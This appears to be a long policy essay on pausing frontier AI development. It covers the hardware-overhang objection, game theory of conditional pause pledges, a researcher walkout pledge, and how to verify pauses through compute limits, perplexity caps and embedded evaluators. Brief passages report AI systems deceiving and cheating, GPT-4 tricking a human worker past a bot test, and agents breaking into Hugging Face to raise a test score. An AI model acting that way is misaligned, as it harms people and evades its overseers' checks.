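The letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, said they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They thought talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from what companies were already doing to people. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, called for regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

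Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Reuters noted in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

The institute replied that people could work on both kinds of harm, and that it had supported European rules on AI and liability. The letter's requests for auditing, liability and watermarks would have helped with present harms, but the pause would not, because it left every existing product on the market. Someone wrongly refused a loan by software in 2023 would have gained nothing from a delay to GPT-5. The critics were right about that, but it is an objection to the pause only if the campaign for it took attention or political effort away from those other measures. Axios reported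 that regulators from Europe to China instead hurried to finish AI rules in the months after the letter.

### Would progress jump when the pause ended?

Opponents of a pause also argued that it would replace gradual progress with sudden progress, according to *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of a 2023 debate. Gradual progress is safer because researchers can find and fix problems in each system before a much stronger one arrives. If laboratories stop training while chips get cheaper and researchers keep having ideas, improvements accumulate, and laboratories can use them all at once when the pause ends. The accumulated computing power is called a hardware overhang.

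The AI researcher Nora Belrose made this case in detail. The computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate it rises 16-fold in ten years, and a laboratory that resumed training after a ten-year pause could use the whole increase in its first run. Belrose doubted that governments could avoid this by lifting the ban gradually, because pressure from countries that had not paused would make them lift it quickly.

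The same rate gives an increase of only about 15% over six months. Laboratories also buy more chips, so suppose that the computing power available for the largest run doubles every six months from all causes. About 33 months separated GPT-3 from GPT-4, enough for five and a half doublings. A six-month pause would make the next gap six and a half doublings, and a five-year pause would make it fifteen and a half. The step after a six-month pause would be somewhat larger than usual, while the step after a five-year pause would be more than a thousand times larger in computing power, which is the kind of jump Belrose feared.

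This objection is therefore weak against the minimum pause the letter asked for, but serious against the much longer halt Yudkowsky wanted. His falling cap on computing power partly addresses it. A long pause would also give companies less reason to buy chips for training, though they would still want them to run existing models. Raising the cap in small steps when the pause ended would be safest, but Belrose reasonably doubts whether politicians would have the patience.

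### What would anyone have done with the time?

Belrose also thought that a pause would harm safety research, because it would limit researchers to testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. Amodei has a similar reason for thinking a pause made little sense in 2023. In September 2026 he questioned what anyone would have done with the extra time, since the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He wrote that studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems was like "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". He favours slowing down now because the models of 2026 do show these behaviours.

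Supporters of the letter have two replies. The first is that some safety researchers already had plenty to do in 2023. Planned Obsolescence called the period "an obvious golden age for alignment work", because models had finally become strong enough for useful experiments on understanding them, changing their behaviour and detecting deception. Its author expected a lot of progress from five years of such work. The second is that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described how testers got the model to trick a human worker into solving a test designed to keep bots out.

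The better reply is that much of what the letter proposed did not depend on how capable the models were. Governments can set up a regulator, train auditors and learn to track computing power while the models are still weak, and this work takes years. The letter asked for outside audits and shared safety protocols three and a half years before Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and common safety standards. If the laboratories had spent six months on these measures in 2023, the industry might have entered the summer of 2026 with some of the checks it then had to improvise.

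Amodei is still right about the technical research. If a pause in 2023 had delayed every later model by six months, researchers would have spent the extra time with GPT-4 and had no more time to study the much more revealing models of 2026. Institutions would have gained six months, so whether the pause was worth having depends on whether companies and governments would have used the time to build them. The laboratories had little desire to stop, so there's little reason to think they would have used it that way voluntarily.

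By 2026, several people who had dismissed or ignored the letter were asking for something like it. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Amodei signed the July employees' statement. Altman now supports pacing, and Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that OpenAI has joined Anthropic in committing to embedded evaluators.

### From a fixed period to conditions

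By September 2023, Tegmark had changed his demand, saying that work on more powerful models should stop until they could meet agreed safety standards, The Decoder reported. On October 22, 2025, his Future of Life Institute published a statement based on the same idea. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until two conditions held. There would have to be "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public would have to be strongly in favour. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was a call for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.

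| | Letter of March 2023 | Statement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What should stop | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence |
| For how long | At least six months | Until both conditions hold |
| Who has to stop | All AI laboratories | Everyone, with nobody named |
| How others would know | "Public and verifiable", with no method given | Not covered |
| Signatures now listed | 31,810 | 134,015 |

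The statement attracted a broader group of signatories. The Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates among the early ones, along with religious leaders and politicians from both left and right. In the institute's polling, 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo, as thezvi noted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

A conditional pause doesn't need a length fixed in advance. Under the 2023 letter, a laboratory could wait six months and resume training without doing any safety work. The 2025 statement would instead require people who want to build superintelligence to persuade scientists and the public first, however long that takes.

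But the statement doesn't say who decides when the conditions hold. Leading AI scientists have disagreed for years about whether advanced AI could escape human control. A few sceptics could prolong the prohibition indefinitely if "broad consensus" means nearly everyone, but if it means a majority on a panel, a government eager to build could choose the panel and declare consensus early. A prohibition with no end date could also last long enough for a large hardware overhang to build up, so Belrose's objection applies more strongly to it than to the letter.

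The statement would also restrict companies less in the short run than the 2023 letter, which would have stopped the next generation of models immediately. No company had superintelligence in October 2025, so each could keep training better models and say that it had not yet reached the forbidden level. As models do more of the work of building their successors, it becomes harder to distinguish ordinary development from development of superintelligence.

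Like the letter, the statement gives no company a reason to stop first. Until governments turn it into law, it binds nobody, and a developer that expects its rivals to build superintelligence has the same reason to continue as it had in 2023. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination that world leaders made at the United Nations in September 2026, but said the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions.

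## How a promise to pause if others do changes the choice

A company that promises to pause if its rivals do takes a much smaller risk than one that pauses and hopes they will follow. Whether such a promise works depends heavily on its wording and on whether anyone would notice a company breaking it.

### Would a company race if it knew its rivals had stopped?

Suppose only two developers matter, and each must choose between pausing and racing without knowing what the other will do. The numbers in the table are invented. They represent everything a developer cares about, including money and safety, and higher is better.

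| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
| One pauses alone | Pauser 0, racer 4 | Pauser 0, racer 2.5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by racing if its rival pauses (4 instead of 3) and also if its rival races (2 instead of 0). So both race and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both paused.

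In the assurance game, racing alone is worth only 2.5, perhaps because the developer is afraid of what it might build. It would rather pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races, so its choice depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to pause. If it puts that probability at p, pausing is worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + 0.5p. The developer should therefore pause only if it is more than 80% confident that its rival will. Two developers that both want a general pause will both race if each is only 70% confident that the other will pause.

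Axios called the AI race a classic prisoner's dilemma, because AI may be safer if everyone slows down but anyone who slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both games. Which one applies depends on whether a company would start training again if it were certain that its rivals had stopped. It probably wouldn't if it feared losing control of its own models, but it probably would if it thought the dangers were manageable and the rewards enormous. Two rivals can also have different preferences, and neither can be sure of the other's.

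### Adding a pledge

Suppose each developer can publicly pledge, "I pause if, and only if, you have made this same pledge." Assume for the moment that no developer can break the pledge.

If both developers pledge, the condition is met, so both pause and each gets a payoff of 3. If one pledges and the other races, the condition fails, so the pledger races too and gets 2 instead of the 0 it would get from an unconditional pause. If the rival pauses without pledging, the condition also fails, and the pledger races alone. The next table shows the developer's own payoff. Where the two games differ, the dilemma's payoff is listed first.

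| Developer's choice | Rival pledges | Rival races | Rival pauses without pledging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | 3 | 2 | 4 or 2.5 |
| Race | 2 | 2 | 4 or 2.5 |
| Pause without pledging | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Pledging is never worse than racing in either game, and it is better if the rival pledges too, so the developer no longer has to be 80% confident before pledging.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) illustrates the same rule with the choice of a divorce lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, a spouse never does worse with the flexible lawyer than with the tough one, whichever the other spouse hires.

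The assurance game has one exception. If the rival has already paused unconditionally, a developer that follows the exact words of its pledge races and gets 2.5, when it could get 3 by pausing too. It could avoid this by promising to pause if the rival has either made the same pledge or paused anyway. In the dilemma, a selfish developer would refuse that version because it would give up the 4 it gets by racing while the rival pauses.

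The pledge combines a threat to race with a promise to pause. The threat is believable without enforcement, because racing is the best reply to a rival that races, but the promise may not be. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains that people need a binding promise whenever an agreement leaves them an incentive to cheat. The assurance game has no such incentive, so the pledge only has to convince the rival that the developer prefers to pause if the rival does. In the dilemma, each developer would gain by racing once the other had paused, so the promise has to be binding.

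Schelling pointed out that a corporation's right to be sued is useful to it, because otherwise nobody could safely lend it money or sign a contract with it. AI companies that promise to pause if others do would need something similar, such as a contract that courts would enforce. But competition law may forbid rivals from making such a contract, and then they would have to rely on a regulator or on their reputations.

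### When cheating pays

Suppose both developers have pledged, and one secretly keeps training. It escapes detection with probability e. If the rival never notices, the cheat gets the payoff for racing alone. If the rival notices, it starts racing too, and both get 2.

In the dilemma, a cheat gets 4e + 2(1 − e) on average, or 2 + 2e, where e is the chance that the cheating goes unnoticed. Keeping its word would get it 3, so cheating is the better choice when e exceeds one half. In the assurance game, a cheat gets 2 + 0.5e on average, which is at most 2.5, and cheating is never the better choice, even if it is certain to go unnoticed.

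The figure of one half depends on the invented payoffs. If racing alone were worth 8, as it might be when AI is speeding up its own development, cheating would be the better choice once e exceeded one sixth. Slow detection also helps the cheat. If a quarter of the pause passes before the rival notices, the cheat gets 2.5 even when caught, and the threshold in the dilemma falls to one third. A 1-point penalty for getting caught would raise the threshold from one half to two thirds.

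An honest developer still has to worry that its rival will cheat. If half of all cheating goes undetected, the honest developer gets an average of 1 when its rival cheats and 3 when its rival doesn't. Racing would give it 2, so the pledge is worth making only if the rival is less than 50% likely to cheat. Better detection, through inspectors or records of chip use, would make the pledge worth making even with a rival more likely to cheat.

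### Promises that wait for each other

Small changes in wording can make a conditional promise ineffective. Suppose each developer says, "I will stop once you have stopped." Both can then keep racing forever without breaking their promises. Kalai and colleagues notice the same problem when two players each commit to match the other, since they can match by both cooperating or by both defecting.

Some pairs of promises can't both be kept. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. Similarly, one AI company might promise to stay level with its rival while the rival promises to stay a month ahead.

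The solution is to make each promise depend on what the other side has promised, not on what it has done. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how this works with computer programs. Each player submits a program to choose for it, and each program can read the other's text. One possible program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself, and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. If only one does, its program defects, and the other player gets at most 2 instead of 3 in the invented dilemma. Neither program has to wait for the other to act. Tennenholtz offered this as an exact meaning for "I will cooperate if you will cooperate", and the pledge in the table is the same rule in ordinary English.

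Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's solutions "very brittle" because they require identical text. If one company pledged to pause for six months and another for 180 days, a strict reader would treat the pledges as different, and both companies would race. Cooper and colleagues study programs that run the opposing program to see what it would do, so programs that behave alike are treated alike. Companies could copy this by asking a neutral person to judge whether two differently worded pledges would lead to the same conduct.

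But if each program starts by running the other, they may never finish. One known fix is for each program to cooperate unconditionally a small fraction of the time and otherwise do what the other would do, so the chain of copying eventually ends with one of them cooperating. For companies, the nearest equivalent might be a very short unconditional pause, similar to the opening step in Osgood's method.

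Kalai and colleagues proved more generally that, in any two-player game with a finite number of choices for each player, there is a set of voluntary conditional commitments that can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least as much as they could secure against a hostile opponent. That minimum is 2 in both of the invented games, so a pledge can sustain a joint pause worth 3 to each developer.

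Conditional commitments can also sustain lopsided deals. Suppose that in the dilemma one developer pauses throughout and the other joins it only three-quarters of the time. The full-time pauser gets 2.25 and its rival gets 3.25, so both still do better than if they raced. A company with a strong bargaining position might hold out for such a deal, and the theorem doesn't specify which deal to choose. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a buyer and a seller choosing among many contracts in an estate agent's office. The sale goes through only if both sign the same contract, so they probably need to talk first. Kalai and colleagues also warn that their commitments are mathematical constructions that may not resemble anything available in real life.

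### Everyone, or just enough

With more than two developers, the pledge has to specify how many of them must join. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, considers a town that has to build a dike six feet high to stop a flood. If too few people help, each helper loses 100. If the town completes the dike, each helper gains 900 and each person who stayed home gains 950. Some people might refuse to help because they fear wasting their effort, and others because they hope to benefit from everyone else's. The corresponding reasons for an AI developer not to pause are the loss from pausing alone and the gain from racing while others pause.

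The mayor can remove the fear of wasted effort with an assurance contract, in which people sign up to help but start work only if enough of them have signed. Each person could still gain 50 by leaving the work to the others. If the mayor requires everyone to sign before work starts, nobody gains by refusing, because the dike won't be built. However, a single refusal then lets the town flood, even if it was a mistake.

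A pause that takes effect only if every developer signs gives each one a veto. If seven developers are each 90% likely to sign, and they decide independently, the chance that all seven will sign is only 48%. The chance that at least five will is 97%. With a threshold of five, though, two developers could keep racing while the others paused, and if those two were close to the frontier, the pause might not be worth having. The organisers should therefore require signatures only from the developers that could spoil the pause. Defining those developers by how much computing power they control, rather than by name, would also cover newcomers.

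Even with a sensible threshold, every developer might refuse to sign. Suppose that signing lowers each developer's payoff by 0.1, perhaps because it worries investors. In the two-developer games, a developer that is sure its rival will refuse has no reason to sign. If both expect refusal, neither signs, and both expectations prove correct. But if a rival that doesn't sign will race, signing is worthwhile whenever the rival is more than 10% likely to sign, far below the 80% that a plain pause required.

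Tabarrok's remedy is to pay the signers if the contract fails. A payment of 0.2 would more than cover the cost of signing, so a developer would do better by signing whatever it expected its rival to do. If both sign, the sponsor pays nothing. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok reports that he and two colleagues have since tested these payments in the laboratory and that they work. Frontier developers would be harder to persuade. A sponsor would have to offer enough to matter to some of the most valuable companies in the world, and a company that knew a rival would never join could sign just to collect the money.

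### Clear terms, dates and small steps

A company might promise to pause if its competitors "take comparable steps". If it later didn't want to pause, it could always find some difference between their steps and its own, and never have to admit that the condition had been met. Schelling noticed the same weakness in threats. If nobody has objectively defined the limit beyond which a threat applies, the other side can see that the threatener has left itself a way out.

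Schelling advised using terms that people can observe, even if those terms are a little arbitrary. An employer can't easily measure a salesman's effort, so it pays him a commission on sales. Developers worry about dangerous capabilities, but they may have to promise something easier to count, such as starting no training run above a stated amount of computation. Others could check that promise, but a company could keep it and still improve its models in other ways.

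The pledge also needs a starting time. If all signers must stop at noon on the first day of the month after the fifth signature, nobody has to wait to see whether the others have stopped. A closing date for signatures is useful too. Without one, a reluctant company can say indefinitely that it is still deciding, while early signers remain committed to terms written for older models.

Schelling observed that when two sides act at the same time, both need to be able to make enforceable promises, but when they act in turn, only the second does. Suppose a developer has irrevocably promised to copy whatever its rival does. The rival then gets 3 by pausing and 2 by racing, so it pauses, even in the prisoner's dilemma. One trustworthy follower could therefore be enough to start a pause between two companies, if the other is willing to move first.

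If neither side can make a large promise believable, they can divide it into smaller ones. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each is tempted to let the other pay first and then keep their own million. If they alternate small contributions instead, neither risks more than one small contribution at a time.

Suppose the two developers split a six-month pause into monthly stages, and each month carries a sixth of the invented payoffs. A company that cheats in the first month of the dilemma gains an extra sixth of a point. If its rival finds out at the end of that month and resumes training, the cheater loses five-sixths of a point over the remaining five months. The honest company loses a third of a point from pausing alone for one month, compared with 2 points for all six.

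This stops working in the last month, when there is no further cooperation to lose. If each company expects the other to cheat then, it has a reason to cheat a month earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every month before that. Companies can avoid this by leaving the end date open, or by making sure they have later agreements that cheating would put at risk. Assuming equal monthly payoffs may also make cooperation on AI look easier than it is, because a month of secret progress at the right moment could be worth more than all the others.

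### The Electoral College and the nuclear test ban

Two existing agreements show how much the choice of threshold matters. A US presidential candidate needs a majority of the electoral votes, 270 of 538, and nearly every state gives all its votes to the candidate who wins that state. States that join the National Popular Vote compact agree to give their votes to the winner of the nationwide popular vote instead, but only once the members together have 270 votes. Until then, each member chooses its electors in the usual way, so joining early doesn't put it at a disadvantage.

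National Popular Vote, the group that campaigns for the compact, reports in *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes* (2026) that 18 states and the District of Columbia have joined, with 222 electoral votes between them. It says that Democrats won control of five more states in November's elections. Those states have 61 electoral votes, and the compact needs 48 more to take effect. The compact's rules don't require any particular state to join, so if one refuses, others with enough votes can take its place.

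The compact deals with several of the traps described above. Vermont General Assembly's *Agreement Among the States to Elect the President by National Popular Vote* requires members to have enacted it "in substantially the same form", which is less strict than Tennenholtz's requirement of identical texts. It applies to an election only if the members have a majority on July 20 of that year. A state can leave, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a president's term doesn't take effect until the next president has qualified for office, so a state can't leave just because it dislikes the result. The campaign's National Popular Vote commentary adds that the members count votes from every state, including those that haven't joined.

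The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature on September 24, 1996, and is still not in force (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). It takes effect 180 days after every state on an attached list has ratified it (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty CTBT*, 2026). The list names the 44 states that had nuclear research or power reactors when governments negotiated the treaty (Reaching Critical Will, *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs*). Nine of the 44 ratifications are still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

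Each of the 44 has a veto. If each state on such a list were 98% likely to ratify and decided independently, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be only 41%. In practice governments also respond to one another's decisions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified it the next year, then revoked its ratification in 2023, citing America's failure to ratify. A declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs now urges the nine to take "individual initiatives", though a conditional agreement ought to make such lone first steps unnecessary.

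There was a reason for the long list of states that must ratify the nuclear test ban treaty before it takes effect. A state that gave up testing while a nuclear-armed enemy continued might feel less safe, and so might a developer that paused while a rival trained a stronger model. The National Popular Vote compact can take effect with only a majority of electoral votes because 270 votes decide an election, whatever the other states do. No group of American AI companies has that kind of control over what happens in China.

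A state that ratified the test ban first would not have to obey it until all the others had ratified, yet nine states still have not ratified it. Some of them may want to keep the option of testing even if everyone else gives it up. The pledge in the invented games was attractive because both developers preferred a joint pause to a joint race, so it would not persuade a developer without that preference.

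The treaty has still been useful, because its preparatory organisation did not wait for the last ratification to build a system that can detect nuclear explosions anywhere in the world. AI companies could similarly start building ways to check on one another before they agree on a pause.

### A pledge for laboratory employees

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted online in May 2026, applies the idea to researchers instead of their employers. Each would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier laboratory signed the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposal lists seven laboratories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI (now SpaceXAI), Alibaba and DeepSeek. It leaves N and K open and suggests first surveying employees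 on whether they would sign any version.

A website would verify that each signer worked at one of the laboratories and keep the signers' names secret until enough people had signed. Meanwhile, it would publish the number of signers at each laboratory, with the laboratories' names disguised.

The promise takes effect once a set number of researchers have signed, so nobody has to wait for a colleague to walk out first. Signers also avoid walking out alone. The published counts could help people who assume that nobody else would sign, although a low count, such as three, might strengthen that assumption.

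Requiring signatures from every laboratory creates the same difficulty as the test ban's list. The author acknowledges that Chinese researchers might face more government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing their jobs, and asks whether a version without Chinese researchers would be worthwhile. That depends on K. If Chinese laboratories are three to seven months behind, American researchers could stop for two or three months without losing the lead. A commenter estimated that the laboratories he considered untrustworthy, including Meta and xAI, were two to five months behind the leader, and concluded that a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to help. A short walkout could therefore have a lower threshold than a long one.

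Using the same N for every laboratory is also awkward, because a hundred people might be a large part of one laboratory's research staff and a small part of another's. A percentage would be fairer, if the organisers could find out how many researchers each laboratory employs.

Even if enough people signed, their employers would not have promised anything. A company could reassign the work to the remaining staff or to AI models, which already write most of the code at some laboratories. Replying to the same commenter, the author thought a walkout would still slow development but conceded that researchers' chance to have a major impact "may be closing".

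Signing also carries risks. A leak could expose signers to their employers before the walkout began, and the author doubts that anyone can verify a work email address without any risk. People who walked out could lose their jobs, and some foreign workers would have only 60 days to find another employer to sponsor their visas. Tabarrok's payments for failed contracts would not help much, because signers would lose most if the pledge succeeded. A fund to replace lost wages and pay for immigration lawyers would be more useful.

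Once the website published the names, colleagues could see who had walked out and who had broken the pledge. Schelling thought people could stake their reputation on a commitment only if it was public. But publishing the names would also give managers a list of people to punish. Someone who stayed in the office and claimed to be doing only safety work could cheat more easily, since the same experiment can often serve both safety and capabilities research.

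The proposal would let signers withdraw if their circumstances changed and expect them to withdraw if they left the laboratory. As the count approached N, some signers would probably get nervous and withdraw, which could keep the pledge from ever reaching it. The organisers could borrow the compact's solution and stop accepting withdrawals for a fixed period before a set deadline, except from people who had changed jobs. They would also need to set a starting date. A month's notice would give signers time to arrange leave and money, but it would also give their employers time to talk them out of it.

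The author argues that even a failed pledge would be useful, because it would show that governments can't rely on AI researchers to restrain the industry. But people could just as easily conclude from a failed pledge that researchers aren't very worried. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which suggests that many of them want a general slowdown. But they were asking the government to act and didn't have to promise anything themselves, so we can't tell from their signatures how many would stop work if enough of their colleagues agreed to.

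## How each side could know that the others had paused

A company that promises to pause if its rivals do has to find out whether they have. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that it would expect to hold back if the other leading companies did too and it could verify that they had. Applying that condition requires deciding which companies it covers, what they must stop doing, and how much evidence is enough. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July thought the tools for coordinating across the frontier did not yet exist, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

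### Which developers have to stop

Product launches are a poor guide to who is near the frontier. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a chart of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The chart included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve, revealing three powerful internal models"). Rivals who judged Anthropic by its products would have underestimated it, and another company could have unreleased models just as far ahead of its products without publishing a chart.

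The promise could instead cover every developer with more than a certain number of chips, since a company needs chips for its experiments as well as for its largest runs. The right threshold depends on which kinds of training have to stop. Few organisations can train a frontier model from scratch, but many more could download a strong open-weight model and train it further with reinforcement learning. A pause in pretraining might therefore need only a handful of members, while a pause in all training would need far more.

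### Counting the computation in a training run

The obvious way to define a pause is by computation, because nobody can train a model without chips and electricity. The limit might be 10^26 additions and multiplications, called operations. An H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15 operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in training. At the training rate, 25,000 H100s would take almost four months to reach the limit.

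Kaplan's December paper shows that such a limit would now restrain little. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used under 10²⁶ operations") quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

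A fixed limit on training computation becomes less restrictive over time, mainly because algorithms improve. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes algorithmic progress as improvements that let a model reach the same capability with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 4 × 10^25 in six months and 1.7 × 10^25 in a year. A company could keep its promise to stay below 10^26 operations and still train a model next year that would take about six times that many today.

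Since June, Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 operations instead. Sixfold yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency would offset that tenfold reduction in about 15 months, so a limit on computation has to keep falling to remain effective. Such a limit also affects companies unequally, because the company with the best algorithms, which McCandlish believes is Anthropic, can do the most within it.

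backslashN concluded that Anthropic's figures were very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computation, because a cluster too small to monitor might soon be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest ones, and guessed that a model as good as Claude Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 operations even with the newest methods. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives another reason not to abandon the measure. Many past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs more than small ones. If that is still true, a developer confined to a small hidden cluster would gain less than sixfold a year, and a limit on computation would also hold back some of the progress in algorithms.

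### Measuring how well a model predicts text

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), Pachocki proposed a measure that reflects improvements in algorithms. Developers would agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and would cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. As a model reads a passage, it gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Suppose the model gave the next four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, and the fourth root of that is about 0.35, the typical probability the model gave to the right token. Perplexity is one divided by this number, or about 2.83, so the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens each time. A better model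 that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.04 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on it sets a minimum.

OpenAI measures its loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems. Between those two points, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47%. No one could have predicted new mathematics from those two percentages, which makes it hard to know where to set a limit.

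Kaplan's first objection is that the loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, so it misses everything the model learns afterwards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) ("Research from Anthropic") lists some of the paper's figures, which pair OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's own index of general capability.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
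| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but only the third-best score. The mismatch is clearer across the history of OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If OpenAI had promised in 2023 never to improve on GPT-4's perplexity, it could have kept the promise and still made nearly all the progress it made until late 2025.

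Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on pretraining. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch's index, against 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. If this result carries over to the leading closed models, which Ivanov is not sure of, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Companies forbidden to improve pretraining would presumably put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

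Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The summer's break-in at Hugging Face gives some reason to agree, since the agents responsible were trying to get a better score on a test.

Kaplan also thinks companies could manipulate the perplexity figure through their choice of training data or test format. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any token containing one, so its perplexity is infinite even though it could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick by reading the training code, but they might struggle to tell whether a company that changed how it divides text into tokens was cheating or doing research.

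Each laboratory also tests its models on its own code, so a loss of 0.80 at OpenAI is not comparable to a loss of 0.80 at Anthropic. This matters less for a pause than for a shared limit. If every company promises not to improve on its own best figure, an auditor only has to compare each company's results with its earlier ones. A shared limit would need a common set of test data, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily assemble.

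They conclude that a cap on perplexity would be better than nothing, as one part of a wider set of limits. For a pause, though, forbidding large training runs makes more sense than capping perplexity, because an inspector who finds one running has found a breach, whatever the model's perplexity.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

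The most developed example is METR's work at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to an assessment that ran from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free.

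This access revealed information that was missing from Anthropic's published reports. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

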